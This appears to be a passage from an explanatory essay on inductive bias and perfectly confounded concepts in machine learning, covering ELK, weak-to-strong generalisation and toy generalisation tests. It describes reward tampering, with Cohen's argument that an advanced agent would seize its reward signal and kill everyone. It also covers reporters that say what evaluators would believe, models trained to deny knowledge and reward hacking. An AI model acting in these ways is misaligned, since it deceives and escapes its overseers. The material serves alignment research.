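An agent that meets the first four conditions considers both hypotheses, sees that it would lose little by testing them, and changes the signal without changing the world. It finds that the reward follows the signal, which gives it a reason to take and keep control of the signal. Under the last two assumptions, people could not stop it. Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind, planning for the long term in an environment it has to learn about, would kill everyone.

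This argument, unlike the 808-bit figure, does not depend on mistakes in the training data. Even if User2 labelled every training example correctly, the agent would still produce the first distinguishing example itself.

Some critics deny that a system trained on rewards would try to obtain reward at all. A program that earns reward by winning at chess might simply try to win at chess. Cohen replies with an agent that keeps getting new video games and plays each one fifty times. It can't do well without forming hypotheses about what earns reward in each game and acting on them. The critics answer that people master new games with expectations about what counts as success, and that people don't devote their lives to maximising dopamine. Cohen's response is that people have innate drives besides whatever they learn from reward. (This partly misses its target, because the critics' own account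 includes a reward system fixed by the genes.)

The video game example shows that a very capable agent must be able to pursue reward deliberately. It doesn't settle whether the agent would do so everywhere, and Cohen adds little beyond saying that the strategy would also work elsewhere.

Cohen concedes more on inductive bias. An agent that had only ever observed chess boards would probably have a strong bias towards the game, because "the world is a chess board" is much shorter than a description of the Earth, a computer on it and a memory cell in the computer. This extra length is the 50,000-bit penalty again, and Cohen expects it to shrink for agents that do economically useful work, because they need a model of the real world anyway. In deliberately optimistic estimates, Cohen gives a 10% chance that the assumption about bias fails for at least 75% of the advanced agents run by developers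 who take no precautions against the problem.

It is also open to dispute whether an agent gives up little by running the experiment. The experiment takes up much of the time that matters to an agent that plans only a short way ahead, and an agent that has stopped learning has no use for the result.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues describe the two concepts for a system that answers questions about an imaginary vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's cameras will show, and a reporter uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer people's questions. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts whatever the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. Another, the human simulator, uses only the plan and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe. If thieves take the diamond and leave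 a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

If the people who answer the training questions make a systematic mistake, the human simulator can copy it and score better than the direct translator. The human simulator may also be the shorter rule. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple fixed rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells, while the people in the example see only coarse counts and think in terms of a few kinds of object. The translator has to include the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, while the simulator only has to include the people's rough rules about how the objects behave. If the patterns are large enough, the simulator is shorter than the translator, so the process concept has an advantage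 even before anybody makes a mistake.

Christiano and colleagues regard inductive bias as the more fundamental obstacle, while they read Yudkowsky as more concerned with errors in the data. They argue that if training favoured the direct translator on perfect data, it would also do so with a small rate of error. For a reporter that needs 10,000 examples, the error rate could be significantly below one in 10,000, and for one that needs a billion, it would have to be about one in a billion. This amounts to expecting no errors at all. Training could still favour a translator with a lead of 50,000 bits despite thousands of errors, but nobody knows how to measure the lead.

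They also suggest ways to reduce labelling errors. Training could penalise an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, so that the model isn't rewarded for imitating arbitrary habits of phrasing. A second AI system could point out how the person might be wrong, and doubtful cases could go unscored.

A more direct approach would reward the reporter for sensitivity to things the camera misses. If two worlds produce identical footage but only one contains the diamond, the direct translator gives different answers in the two worlds, while the human simulator gives the same answer in both. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 proposals for solving the problem, gives a counterexample in which a human simulator uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that fit the footage, then reports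 on that world. Its answers vary as required, but they are unrelated to whether the diamond is there.

### Strong students of weak teachers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) provides evidence on how often real learners copy their labeller's mistakes. Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels produced by weaker ones, then compared each student with its weak supervisor and with a copy of the student trained on correct labels. A student that had learned the process concept perfectly would have copied all of its supervisor's mistakes and been exactly as accurate.

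The students usually did better than that. In the conference version, Burns and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. This required an extra loss term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions even where they contradicted the supervisor.

Still, the students copied some mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right, and the students trained without the extra term often agreed noticeably more than that. The copying also grew during training. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment instead of training to the end recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap between the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues could find that moment only by checking against the correct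 answers, which someone who has just weak labels doesn't have.

This timing fits other research on noisy data. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that networks learn consistent patterns before they fit particular errors. It also reports that language models tolerate many isolated calculation errors in worked solutions but are harmed by even a few logical errors that invalidate every later step.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This can be reconciled with Yudkowsky's argument that a sufficiently intelligent learner will model its labeller. The students' earlier training on text had taught them a lot about the tasks but nothing in particular about how a small language model goes wrong, so they needed few bits to represent the correct answers and many to represent the supervisor's mistakes. They also had few labels, which put them far from the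 point in the table where representing the mistakes saves more bits than it takes. In further tests, students did better when the supervisor's mistakes were harder for them to imitate.

Burns and colleagues warn that this advantage may not last. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, which would make people's mistakes easy to copy.

### Which mistakes a student inherits

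Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for linear learners, whose predictions are weighted sums of the labels they train on. Take a student that can represent only certain patterns in the data. Its supervisor's error splits into a part $e_{\parallel}$ that lies within those patterns and a part $e_{\perp}$ that lies outside them. The student's mean squared error is

$$R = A + \lVert e_{\parallel} \rVert^2,$$

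where $A$ is the error it would make even with correct labels. The student inherits the first part of the supervisor's error completely and filters out the rest. Li and Cai describe two worlds in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the supervisors' largest errors fall outside what the student can represent.

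If a student could represent everything, $A$ would be zero and the student would inherit all of the supervisor's error. The formula is therefore consistent with both Burns and Yudkowsky. A student surpasses its supervisor because it can't represent some of the supervisor's mistakes, and it loses this protection as it becomes able to represent them. Fine-tuned language models aren't linear learners, though, so the formula doesn't show when this would happen to them.

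Without correct labels, we can't tell whether a particular student will improve on its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs and the same supervisors' answers. Training on one supervisor's labels makes the student worse than that supervisor in the first world and better in the second. In at least one of these worlds, any procedure that sees no correct labels will be wrong at least half the time about whether the student is better or worse than the supervisor. This applies the two-worlds argument from perfect confounding to the question of whether to trust a labeller.

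A student's prior knowledge also matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks to explain how a student that scores 60% can learn from a teacher that scores 70% and reach 75%. It pursues the explanation that the two know different things, and Li and Cai cite evidence that gains depend on this complementarity as well as on accuracy. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this in a simple model. Their student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and uses its earlier training for hard features that the teacher can't capture.

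A 2025 essay, also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the effect to learning from a textbook full of typos. Students who consider only grammatical sentences can't learn to predict the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. The essay argues that this must fail once the student model is strong enough, and has enough labels, to imitate the weak model's mistakes. But imitation takes a surprising amount of ability, just as a computer has to be much more powerful than an old games console to emulate it faithfully. The failure would come sooner if the student's earlier training data contained a lot of the weak model's output.

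The essay's proposed remedy is to cap the total influence of the weak labels, so that each additional label counts for less. In the strawberry example, this would stop the 808 bits from growing without limit. But the correct labels would count for less too, and a learner that needed a million of them to recognise strawberries would do worse.

More accurate labels aren't always better for the student, at least in one experiment. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) replaced some of the labels in a training method with ones from other language models. With labels from a small 8-billion-parameter model, the reduction in unwanted behaviour grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. With labels from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model, it shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The paper suggests that the stronger model's labels were too systematic and led the student to pick up false patterns. It also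 suggests that those labels may simply have come from too different a distribution, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### When learners do copy

With enough training, networks can reproduce almost any mistake in their training set. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) examined networks that had fitted 99–100% of their wrong labels. A test based on how each example would change the network's parameters still ranked a wrong label as more suspect than a right one about 95% of the time. However, a network can fit a wrong label by memorising that one example, without learning anything about why the labeller makes mistakes.

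Mistakes that carry over to new inputs are better evidence of copying. One example comes from word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or a business. The standard supervised systems had stayed at 79–83% for a decade. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) had a frontier language model relabel the usual training text, then retrained three of these systems with nothing else changed. Their scores rose by several points on test sets that hadn't been relabelled. Errors in the old labels had therefore been lowering their scores, but the result doesn't show how many of those errors were regular and how many random, since both kinds can lower accuracy.

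In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". In addition problems, for example, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The name in the prompt showed when the error applied, and the models learned to answer as Bob would.

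A model can copy its labeller's mistakes in its outputs and still represent the truth internally. Mallen and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Alice's questions and then applied them to Bob's. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when they trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones.

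These models still needed the truth whenever the prompt mentioned Alice, which gave training a reason to preserve it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models trained to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying any knowledge of it. The most effective way to extract the fact was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model continue it. These models, too, needed the fact for their other answers. Neither experiment shows how much of the truth would remain in a model if its labeller always made the same mistake and its training never required the right answer.

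Probes trained on Alice's questions also had perfectly confounded labels. "The correct answer" and "what the model is about to output" always agree on those questions, so a probe could learn to detect either one. On Bob's questions, where the two differ, probes on the models' middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers were less predictable.

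## What a toy test under perfect confounding measures

Training probes on Alice's questions and testing them on Bob's is an example of a common experimental design. The experimenter trains a learner on examples where two concepts give the same label, tests it on examples where they give different labels, and counts how many of its answers match each concept.

*What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) explains the idea with a question. If a function turns 3 into 6, what does it turn 4 into? The answer is 6 if the function always returns 6, 7 if it adds three, and 8 if it doubles. The example fits all three rules, so a learner that answers 8 every time must have got its preference for doubling from something other than the example.

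McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) used English grammar in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* To turn "The cat will chase the dog that can swim" into a question, a network could move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or it could move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules move "will". If both rules move the same auxiliary in every training sentence, they are perfectly confounded. "The cat that can swim will sleep" separates them, because moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the cat that can swim sleep?" and moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the cat that swim will sleep?"

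In a strawberry version of the test, a network would learn to label scenes in which User2 never errs. It would then be tested on plastic strawberries convincing enough to get the button pressed, and on real strawberries when the button is jammed.

### The agreement score

Write $f$ for the trained network, $h$ for a concept, and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for the test cases. The network's agreement with the concept is the share of test cases on which they give the same label:

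$$A_h(f) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = h(x_i)].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. If the labels are yes or no, and the intended concept $c$ and the process concept $p$ disagree on every test case, then each answer matches exactly one of them. So

$$A_c(f) + A_p(f) = 1.$$

A network that agrees with "strawberry" on 90% of the test cases therefore agrees with "button pressed" on the other 10%, so the "button pressed" score adds no information.

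The two scores add up to 1 only if the test leaves out cases where the concepts agree. In the earlier set of 1,000 deployment cases, the concepts agree on 600 and differ on 400. A network that always follows the button scores 100% for "button pressed" and still scores 60% for "strawberry", because both concepts give the same answer in those 600 cases. Someone who saw only the 60% might think the network tended slightly toward "strawberry", even though it followed the button in all 400 cases where the concepts differ.

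With more than two possible answers, the scores can also add up to less than 1. A network that writes questions can produce a sentence that neither grammar rule allows, and an agent in a maze can fail to reach any object. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested maze-running agents on pairs of objects and recorded which object the agent reached first, or "neither" if it reached none within 200 steps. Without that third outcome, an agent that got lost would be counted as having chosen an object.

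### Swapping the intended concept

Suppose the designers in the strawberry room get a network that agrees with their intended concept on 90% of the test. The owners of the button factory, using the same program, examples and random numbers, would get the same network with the same test answers, but it would agree with their intended concept on 10% of the test.

The learner is the same in both projects. Its average score across the two is 50%, as it would be for any possible learner. If the test measured a general ability to work out what designers mean, learners with more of that ability should average higher.

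The 90% measures a bias specific to this pair of concepts, this way of encoding the inputs, and this training procedure.

The encoding affects which concept is easier to compute. If the network receives the button as a single number but has to find the strawberry in thousands of pixels, the button is easier. An experimenter could reverse this by supplying a single number for the strawberry and a blurry video of User2's hand for the button. The concepts and labels would stay the same, but a network that tends to learn whatever is easiest to compute might well learn the strawberry instead of the button.

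The training procedure matters too, even the parts that seem unrelated to the concepts. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, compare the updates a network receives with those the training loss alone would produce, and treat the difference as a hidden penalty. Their method recovers the known result that stopping training early acts like a penalty on large weights. It also detects a penalty of this kind from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. McCoy and colleagues found that every architectural factor they investigated qualitatively changed how their networks generalised.

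An agent's preference for strawberries over buttons is weak evidence of how it would choose between strawberries and farms. Brown and Young therefore tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a numerical score, with a bigger gap between two objects meaning a more reliable choice between them. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. An agent's choices can therefore be orderly even when its training didn't determine them, and a ranking over many concepts is more useful than a score for one pair. But the ranking still describes a bias, and it changed with the objects each agent had trained on and the order in which it met them.

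The language of these experiments can hide the role of the designers' intention. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training language models on multiple-choice questions whose right answer is always option A, and calls the answer's position a "spurious feature". The name is reasonable, since hardly anybody wants a model that always picks A, but "spurious" reflects what the experimenters wanted, and the training data are equally consistent with wanting a model that always picks A.

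Most people who label strawberries want the learner to identify strawberries. An experimenter could measure how well a learner's bias fits what people usually want by collecting hundreds of concept pairs from real projects. A toy test with one pair provides a single data point for that measurement.

The swap can also serve as a control experiment for a method meant to find the intended concept, perhaps by using a written instruction. Researchers can train the method twice on the same confounded examples, once with the instruction for the strawberry project and once with the instruction for the button factory. A method that ignores the instruction will average 50% over the two runs, while one that uses it properly could score 100% in both. Only the second run can distinguish the two, because a biased learner could score 100% in the first without using the instruction.

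### Three versions of the strawberry environment

Yudkowsky's proposed toy model includes both a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes and actions that press the button. Testing them together would make the result hard to interpret, because they measure different things.

If User2 makes no mistakes in training and the learner can't reach the button, the concepts are perfectly confounded and the test measures only bias. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves a matching result about systems that answer questions for an evaluator. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situations, a training method that doesn't favor any fully capable system over another may return either an honest system or one that says whatever the evaluator would believe. Real training methods probably favor some systems over others,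 and this version of the test measures the direction of that bias.

In the second version, User2 accepts some plastic strawberries during training. The labels now favour the process concept, so the test shows whether the learner's bias outweighs that evidence. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will copy the evaluator. By their definition, a fully capable system behaves as well as possible on the training objective under every change to the environment. Ordinary training can fall far short of that, as it did with the cheese-seeking mice that kept running to the corner when 1% of the mazes penalised it, so the outcome for real networks has to be measured.

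Varying the error rate is a good way to measure the strength of a learner's bias. Two learners might both choose "strawberry" in every run when the labels are perfect. With regular errors, one might switch to the process concept when 0.1% of labels are wrong, and the other only at 10%. The switching point shows how strong the bias is, which the perfectly confounded test can't show once a learner always chooses the same side. The experimenter has to keep the number of examples fixed, because the same rate of regular errors can overcome a stronger bias when there is more data. Training a comparison group with the same number of labels flipped at random also helps. If those networks change as much as the others, the change comes from the noise rather than the pattern in User2's mistakes.

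The test cases also need some thought, because a learner that gives up the pure strawberry rule could adopt any of several others. Suppose plastic strawberries were the only fakes in training.

| Rule the learner may have adopted | Plastic strawberry | Wax strawberry that would fool User2 | Robot presses the button, pedestal empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | no | no | no |
| Strawberry or plastic strawberry | yes | no | no |
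| Whatever User2 would take for a strawberry | yes | yes | no |
| Button pressed | yes | yes | yes |

A test that used only plastic strawberries would not distinguish among the last three rules, although a system that could build robots would behave very differently depending on which one it followed.

The third version is for learners that act. The labels are perfect and the button is out of reach throughout training. At test time, a door opens and the agent can reach it. This tests how the agent's learned concept guides its actions, but the result is harder to interpret than a label. If the agent stands still, the experimenter learns almost nothing about its goal. If it walks past the button to fetch a strawberry, it may have strawberries as its goal, but it may also have learned a habit of walking towards red things, or be unable to work out that it could press the button itself.

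Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a system keeping its abilities in a new situation but using them for the wrong goal. The system has to be competent at pursuing that goal, so failing at the intended one isn't enough. In the strawberry room, the experimenter could check competence by rewarding a separate copy of the agent for pressing the button. If even that copy can't learn to press it, the original's failure to press is uninformative.

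The agent must also stop learning before the door opens. Otherwise its first rewarded press would give it evidence for the process concept, and the test would no longer measure its original bias.

Recording how long any interference lasts may be useful. In REALab, where the gap between two blocks stores the reward, Kumar and colleagues designed the system to return one block to its proper distance from a fixed starting point whenever it writes a new reward, but never to reset the other. Pushing the first block therefore corrupts the reward only until the next write, while pushing the second corrupts it permanently. A log that records only whether the button was pressed would not distinguish an agent that bumps into it once from one that wedges it down.

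### One network or a hundred

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and how the training examples are shuffled. Networks trained with different seeds tend to give the same answer when the labels support only one, but when two answers fit the labels equally well, the seed may determine which one a network gives.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets. Each training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the counts. The test included strings like "))((", which have equal counts but are not properly nested. The researchers trained 15 networks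 for each combination of settings, using five random seeds for the starting weights and three for the order of the data. Networks with two or three layers could end up with either rule, depending on the settings and the seeds.

A single run is therefore weak evidence about a learner. Even if ten networks out of ten choose "strawberry", the true rate of the other choice could be as high as one in four, since $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05. If a hundred out of a hundred choose it, the limit falls to 3%. Testing one network on more cases doesn't help, because it only adds detail about that network.

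An average over seeds also hides a distinction that matters in use. Here are three imaginary sets of ten networks.

| Results for ten networks | Average agreement with "strawberry" | Networks that always follow "strawberry" | Networks that always follow "button pressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 100%, five at 0% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| All ten at 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| All ten at 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

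In the first set, each network follows a definite rule, and testing it on a few plastic strawberries would be enough to identify that rule. A company could run this test and discard a network that had learned the wrong rule. In the second set, there is no good network to keep, and how a network labelled one fake is a poor guide to how it will label the next.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni report the share of seeds that follow a rule on every test case, which they call the fraction of perfect agreement. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add the share of each network's answers that fit the rule. The two measures are best read together, because perfect agreement alone would not show the strong preference in the last row of the table, and it also depends on the number of test cases. A network that follows a rule 99% of the time has a 96% chance of a perfect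 score on four cases, but only about a 61% chance on fifty.

A small test set may have affected one of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's results. They taught networks to translate single symbols, and to write the translation three times when a modifier meaning "thrice" came first. Putting more "thrice" examples into training left fewer for the test, and eventually only four. At that point, 75% of the convolutional networks, which are built around local patterns, applied the modifier correctly in all four cases. Wilson and Frank kept the test at about fifty cases, and just one of their 300 convolutional networks got them all right. But they also raised the number of symbols from 40 to 100, which made "thrice" examples rarer in training, so the larger test probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

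One reason a network can give mixed answers is that it hasn't settled. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers from 50 seeds on the question-forming task, with various mixtures of ordinary statements for the networks to copy. All of them did equally well on held-out sentences of the familiar kind. On the separating sentences, the networks whose scores had stabilised ended at either 0% or 100%, while the scores of others kept swinging as training went on, so their results depended on when training stopped.

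In other cases, the network learns a rule that isn't on the experimenter's list. When Li and colleagues plotted their networks by the answers they gave, they found the expected clusters for counting and nesting, and a small one in between. The networks in the small cluster had a definite rule for the unfamiliar strings. They answered "yes" if the first bracket was an opening one and "no" if it wasn't. They didn't follow this rule on strings like the training ones, where it would have mislabelled half of the negative examples. The rule showed up only on the separating strings, and not in any ordinary measure of performance.

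### The rule that the test left out

An unlisted rule can do more damage than this, because it can give exactly the same answers as a listed one. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's best-known task ran into this problem. It has four training examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| aaaaaaaaa | a |
| aaaabaaaa | b |
| bbbbbbbbb | b |
| bbbbabbbb | a |

The toy test uses two rules. Under the hierarchical rule, the string is a set of nested layers, like brackets inside brackets, and the output is the symbol at the centre. Under the linear rule, the output is the fifth symbol from the left. Each training string has nine symbols, so the fifth is the central one and both rules give the same output.

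To tell the two rules apart, Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested the networks on shorter and longer strings of the same shape. For "aabaa", the hierarchical rule gives the central symbol, "b", and the linear rule gives the fifth, "a". They trained 100 networks of each type. All the convolutional networks followed the linear rule on every test string. Among the transformers, 69% followed the hierarchical rule on every string and none followed the linear one. They concluded that transformers have a hierarchical bias, and noted that some linguists have argued for a similar bias in children learning grammar.

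Wilson and Frank noticed that a third rule, outputting the symbol that occurs least often, also fits the four examples. In "aabaa" that symbol is "b", which is also the central symbol. The two match in every string of that shape because the symbol that differs is always in the middle. The hierarchical rule and this counting rule were perfectly confounded in the test as well as in the training data.

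The experimenters were therefore in the same position as the strawberry learner, and more seeds or more strings of the same kind wouldn't have helped them. Kharitonov and Chaabouni also had a second, more sensitive measure, which is how much information a learner needs to encode the test answers that a rule would give. For the transformers, the hierarchical rule's answers took about 5 nats (a unit of information, like bits) and the linear rule's took about 35. But the counting rule gives the same answers as the hierarchical rule on those strings, so its answers take exactly the same number of nats.

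Wilson and Frank moved the odd symbol away from the centre. They point out that separating all three rules takes a combination of strings, because there are only two possible outputs, so at least two of the rules must agree on any single string.

| Input | Hierarchical: central symbol | Linear: fifth symbol | Counting: rarest symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabaa | b | a | b |
| abaaa | a | a | b |
| aaaab | a | b | b |

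Each rule gives a different column of answers, so a network that sticks to one of the three will reveal which. (A network that always says "b" would look like a counter here, which is why the test also needs the same strings with the letters exchanged.)

Wilson and Frank trained 100 transformers with the same settings as before. On the wider test, 79% followed the counting rule throughout, and none followed the hierarchical rule throughout. The convolutional networks kept their linear preference, at 84%. The original measurement correctly showed that the transformers had given the central symbol, but that symbol was also the rarest.

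Wilson and Frank tested whether richer training data would bring out a hierarchical preference, using 40 strings of different lengths with mirrored layers around a centre. The varied lengths ruled out the linear rule, but the central symbol was still the rarest wherever a string had two different symbols, so the hierarchical and counting rules both still fit the data. All 100 transformers now followed the counting rule. Next they added brackets around each layer to mark the nesting, and the share of convolutional networks that always gave the central symbol rose from none to 74%. Wilson and Frank suspect that this had little to do with hierarchy, since the brackets had created another rule that a network could follow, which was to look for the symbol with an opening bracket on its left and a closing one on its right.

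The training settings also affected the results. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's checks, the share of transformers that always gave the central symbol was 5% with no dropout, 100% with a dropout rate of 0.2, and 69% with a rate of 0.5, which they used in the main experiment. The share also reached 100% when they used more numbers to represent each symbol. In another type of network, Kharitonov and Chaabouni found hierarchical preferences where McCoy and colleagues had found linear ones, and they suggest that a low dropout rate explains the earlier result.

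Wilson and Frank tested small transformers trained on a few artificial strings, so their finding doesn't show that transformers can't learn hierarchical rules. They note that large transformers trained on ordinary language do well on tests of hierarchical grammar.

Counting may not be the right explanation, either. The rule "output the first symbol that differs from the opening one, if there is one" also fits the four training examples, and it gives "b" for all three strings in the table above. Wilson and Frank's full test does rule out this explanation for the 79%, because the test includes strings like "abbbb", where the rule gives "b" but the rarest symbol is "a". But someone had to think of including such strings. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives a stranger example, in which a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is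 always red. Few experimenters would think to test for a rule that swaps the two answers whenever that pixel is another colour, but this rule fits the training data perfectly, and a network could represent it almost as easily as the normal one.

Wilson and Frank recommend considering the widest possible range of rules. Nobody can list them all, so it also makes sense to look at the answers, as Li and colleagues did, and not only at the scores for rules chosen in advance.

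### What to report

Someone reading about such a test needs enough detail to tell a bias from an ability, and one rule from another that happens to match it. At a minimum, the write-up should give:

- the concepts under comparison, any other rules known to fit the training data, and the test cases that separate each pair;
- how the experimenters made sure that no distinguishing example got into training, or the rate of such examples if some did, and whether the labeller made regular mistakes;
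- how the learner received its inputs, the architecture and training settings, and what happened when these changed;
- the number of seeds and the result for each one, with "neither" counted separately, and whether the scores were still moving when training stopped;
- for agents, whether they could carry out both options and whether they were still learning during the test.

The write-up should state which rule the answers followed, without calling the result a success or a failure at finding the intended concept. For the four-string task, it might read: "We trained 100 one-layer transformers on four nine-symbol strings, with a dropout rate of 0.5. On test strings with the odd symbol in any position, 79 always gave the rarest symbol. The other 21 did not follow any one of our three rules on every test string."

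## What networks trained from scratch choose

A network that starts from random weights has no earlier learning, so it is the simplest kind in which to study inductive bias. Pictures are convenient training data because experimenters can draw them and control every feature.

### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew simple objects that varied in shape, colour and texture. In their confounded training sets, they made two of these features perfectly correlated (every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange), so that either was enough to predict the label, and varied the third independently. They trained two standard image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on 4,900 such images in seven classes.

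They then froze each network and trained a decoder, a linear probe like those in the Alice and Bob experiments, to read an object's features from the upper layers. When colour and shape both predicted the label, the decoder read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet and shape much less accurately. When shape and texture both predicted it, the decoder read shape better than texture. ResNet-50 gave the same order. (Hermann and Lampinen did not pair colour with texture, so colour's lead over texture is an inference.)

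Untrained networks already had this order. A decoder attached to random weights read colour best, then shape, then texture. This makes sense for colour, since a red object raises the values in an image's red channel wherever it sits, and even random filters pass that difference on, whereas shape depends on how the pixels are arranged. Training widened the gap. In some layers, it made the feature the network did not favour harder to read than it had been at random weights, even though that feature predicted every label.

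The decoders measured what the layers represent, which may differ from what the network uses to answer. The networks' answers could not show which feature they relied on, because the held-out images kept the same pairing of features. In another of the paper's experiments, the inputs were strings of 32 binary numbers. Half of each string carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one that depends on a combination of inputs. Decoders could read the easy feature fairly well even when it had nothing to do with the label, but they could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. So finding colour in a layer is weak evidence that the network answers by colour. Finding little trace of shape is better evidence, because a network can hardly use a feature that its upper layers have mostly lost.

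For the binary strings, Hermann and Lampinen tested which feature the network relied on by making one feature uninformative and measuring how far accuracy fell. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already preferred the easy feature when that one matched 80% of the time. At least with 256 training examples, ease of extraction outweighed the difference in reliability.

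### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how often it indicates the right label. Its availability is whatever makes a network more likely to use it than the statistics alone would justify. Perfectly confounded concepts are equally predictive on the training data, so on this account their availability determines which one the network uses.

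By itself, that claim is close to a tautology. If availability means "whatever makes a network use a feature", then networks use the more available feature by definition. The claim has content only if somebody can set or measure availability without looking at the trained network.

Hermann and colleagues set it by hand. Each of their examples begins as two numbers, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$, whose signs tend to match the label. The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

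$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions and the factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ control how strongly each feature shows up. Multiplying a feature by 10 adds no information about the label. It only makes the feature louder.

The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut's predictivity was never higher. The experimenters trained networks on 3,200 examples, tested them on 900 points spread evenly over the possible values of the two features, and averaged the results over ten runs. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would rely somewhat on the shortcut. The experimenters therefore subtracted the ideal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's and called the difference shortcut bias.

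When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the louder one. When the shortcut was 64 times as loud, they were biased towards it even when its predictivity was 0.85. Deeper networks were more biased. Networks without a nonlinear activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input before passing the result on) had very little bias.

A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer agrees. If the layer is linear, loudness makes no difference. If it uses ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the network relies more on the shortcut whenever

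$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c,$$

where $\mu$ is a number that grows with predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to $\mu \approx 1.28$ and one of 0.85 to $\mu \approx 1.04$, so the weaker feature should win once it is about 1.24 times as loud. The derivation uses several approximations, and I would not expect a real network to switch at exactly that ratio. For equally predictive features the formula is simpler still: the louder one wins.

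In images, an object's size can play the same role as loudness. When the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features, ResNet-18 favoured the larger object. It favoured the shortcut object even when that object was less predictive, provided it covered four times the area of the other. Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background often indicates the kind of bird. Networks relied on the background more than its predictivity warranted. Accuracy on birds against misleading backgrounds rose when the experimenters enlarged the bird, cut patches out of the background or removed the background's colour.

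In all these experiments, some training examples separated the features and provided evidence for the more predictive one, yet the networks still favored the other. Perfectly confounded data contains no such evidence, so a much smaller difference in availability could be enough to determine which feature a network uses.

### Simple by which measure?

A common explanation for such choices is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit their data with simple functions. It is hard to test without a definition of "simple", and researchers have offered many. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several, including:

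- the fewest straight pieces in the boundary between the classes;
- the lowest frequency, meaning an output that changes slowly as the input changes;
- the fewest parameters a network needs to learn the function;
- the easiest to decode from an untrained network;
- the shortest computer program.

Paren predicts that these measures will agree closely except on carefully constructed functions. But toy tests consist of such functions, and the measures disagree in one case from Paren's own experiments.

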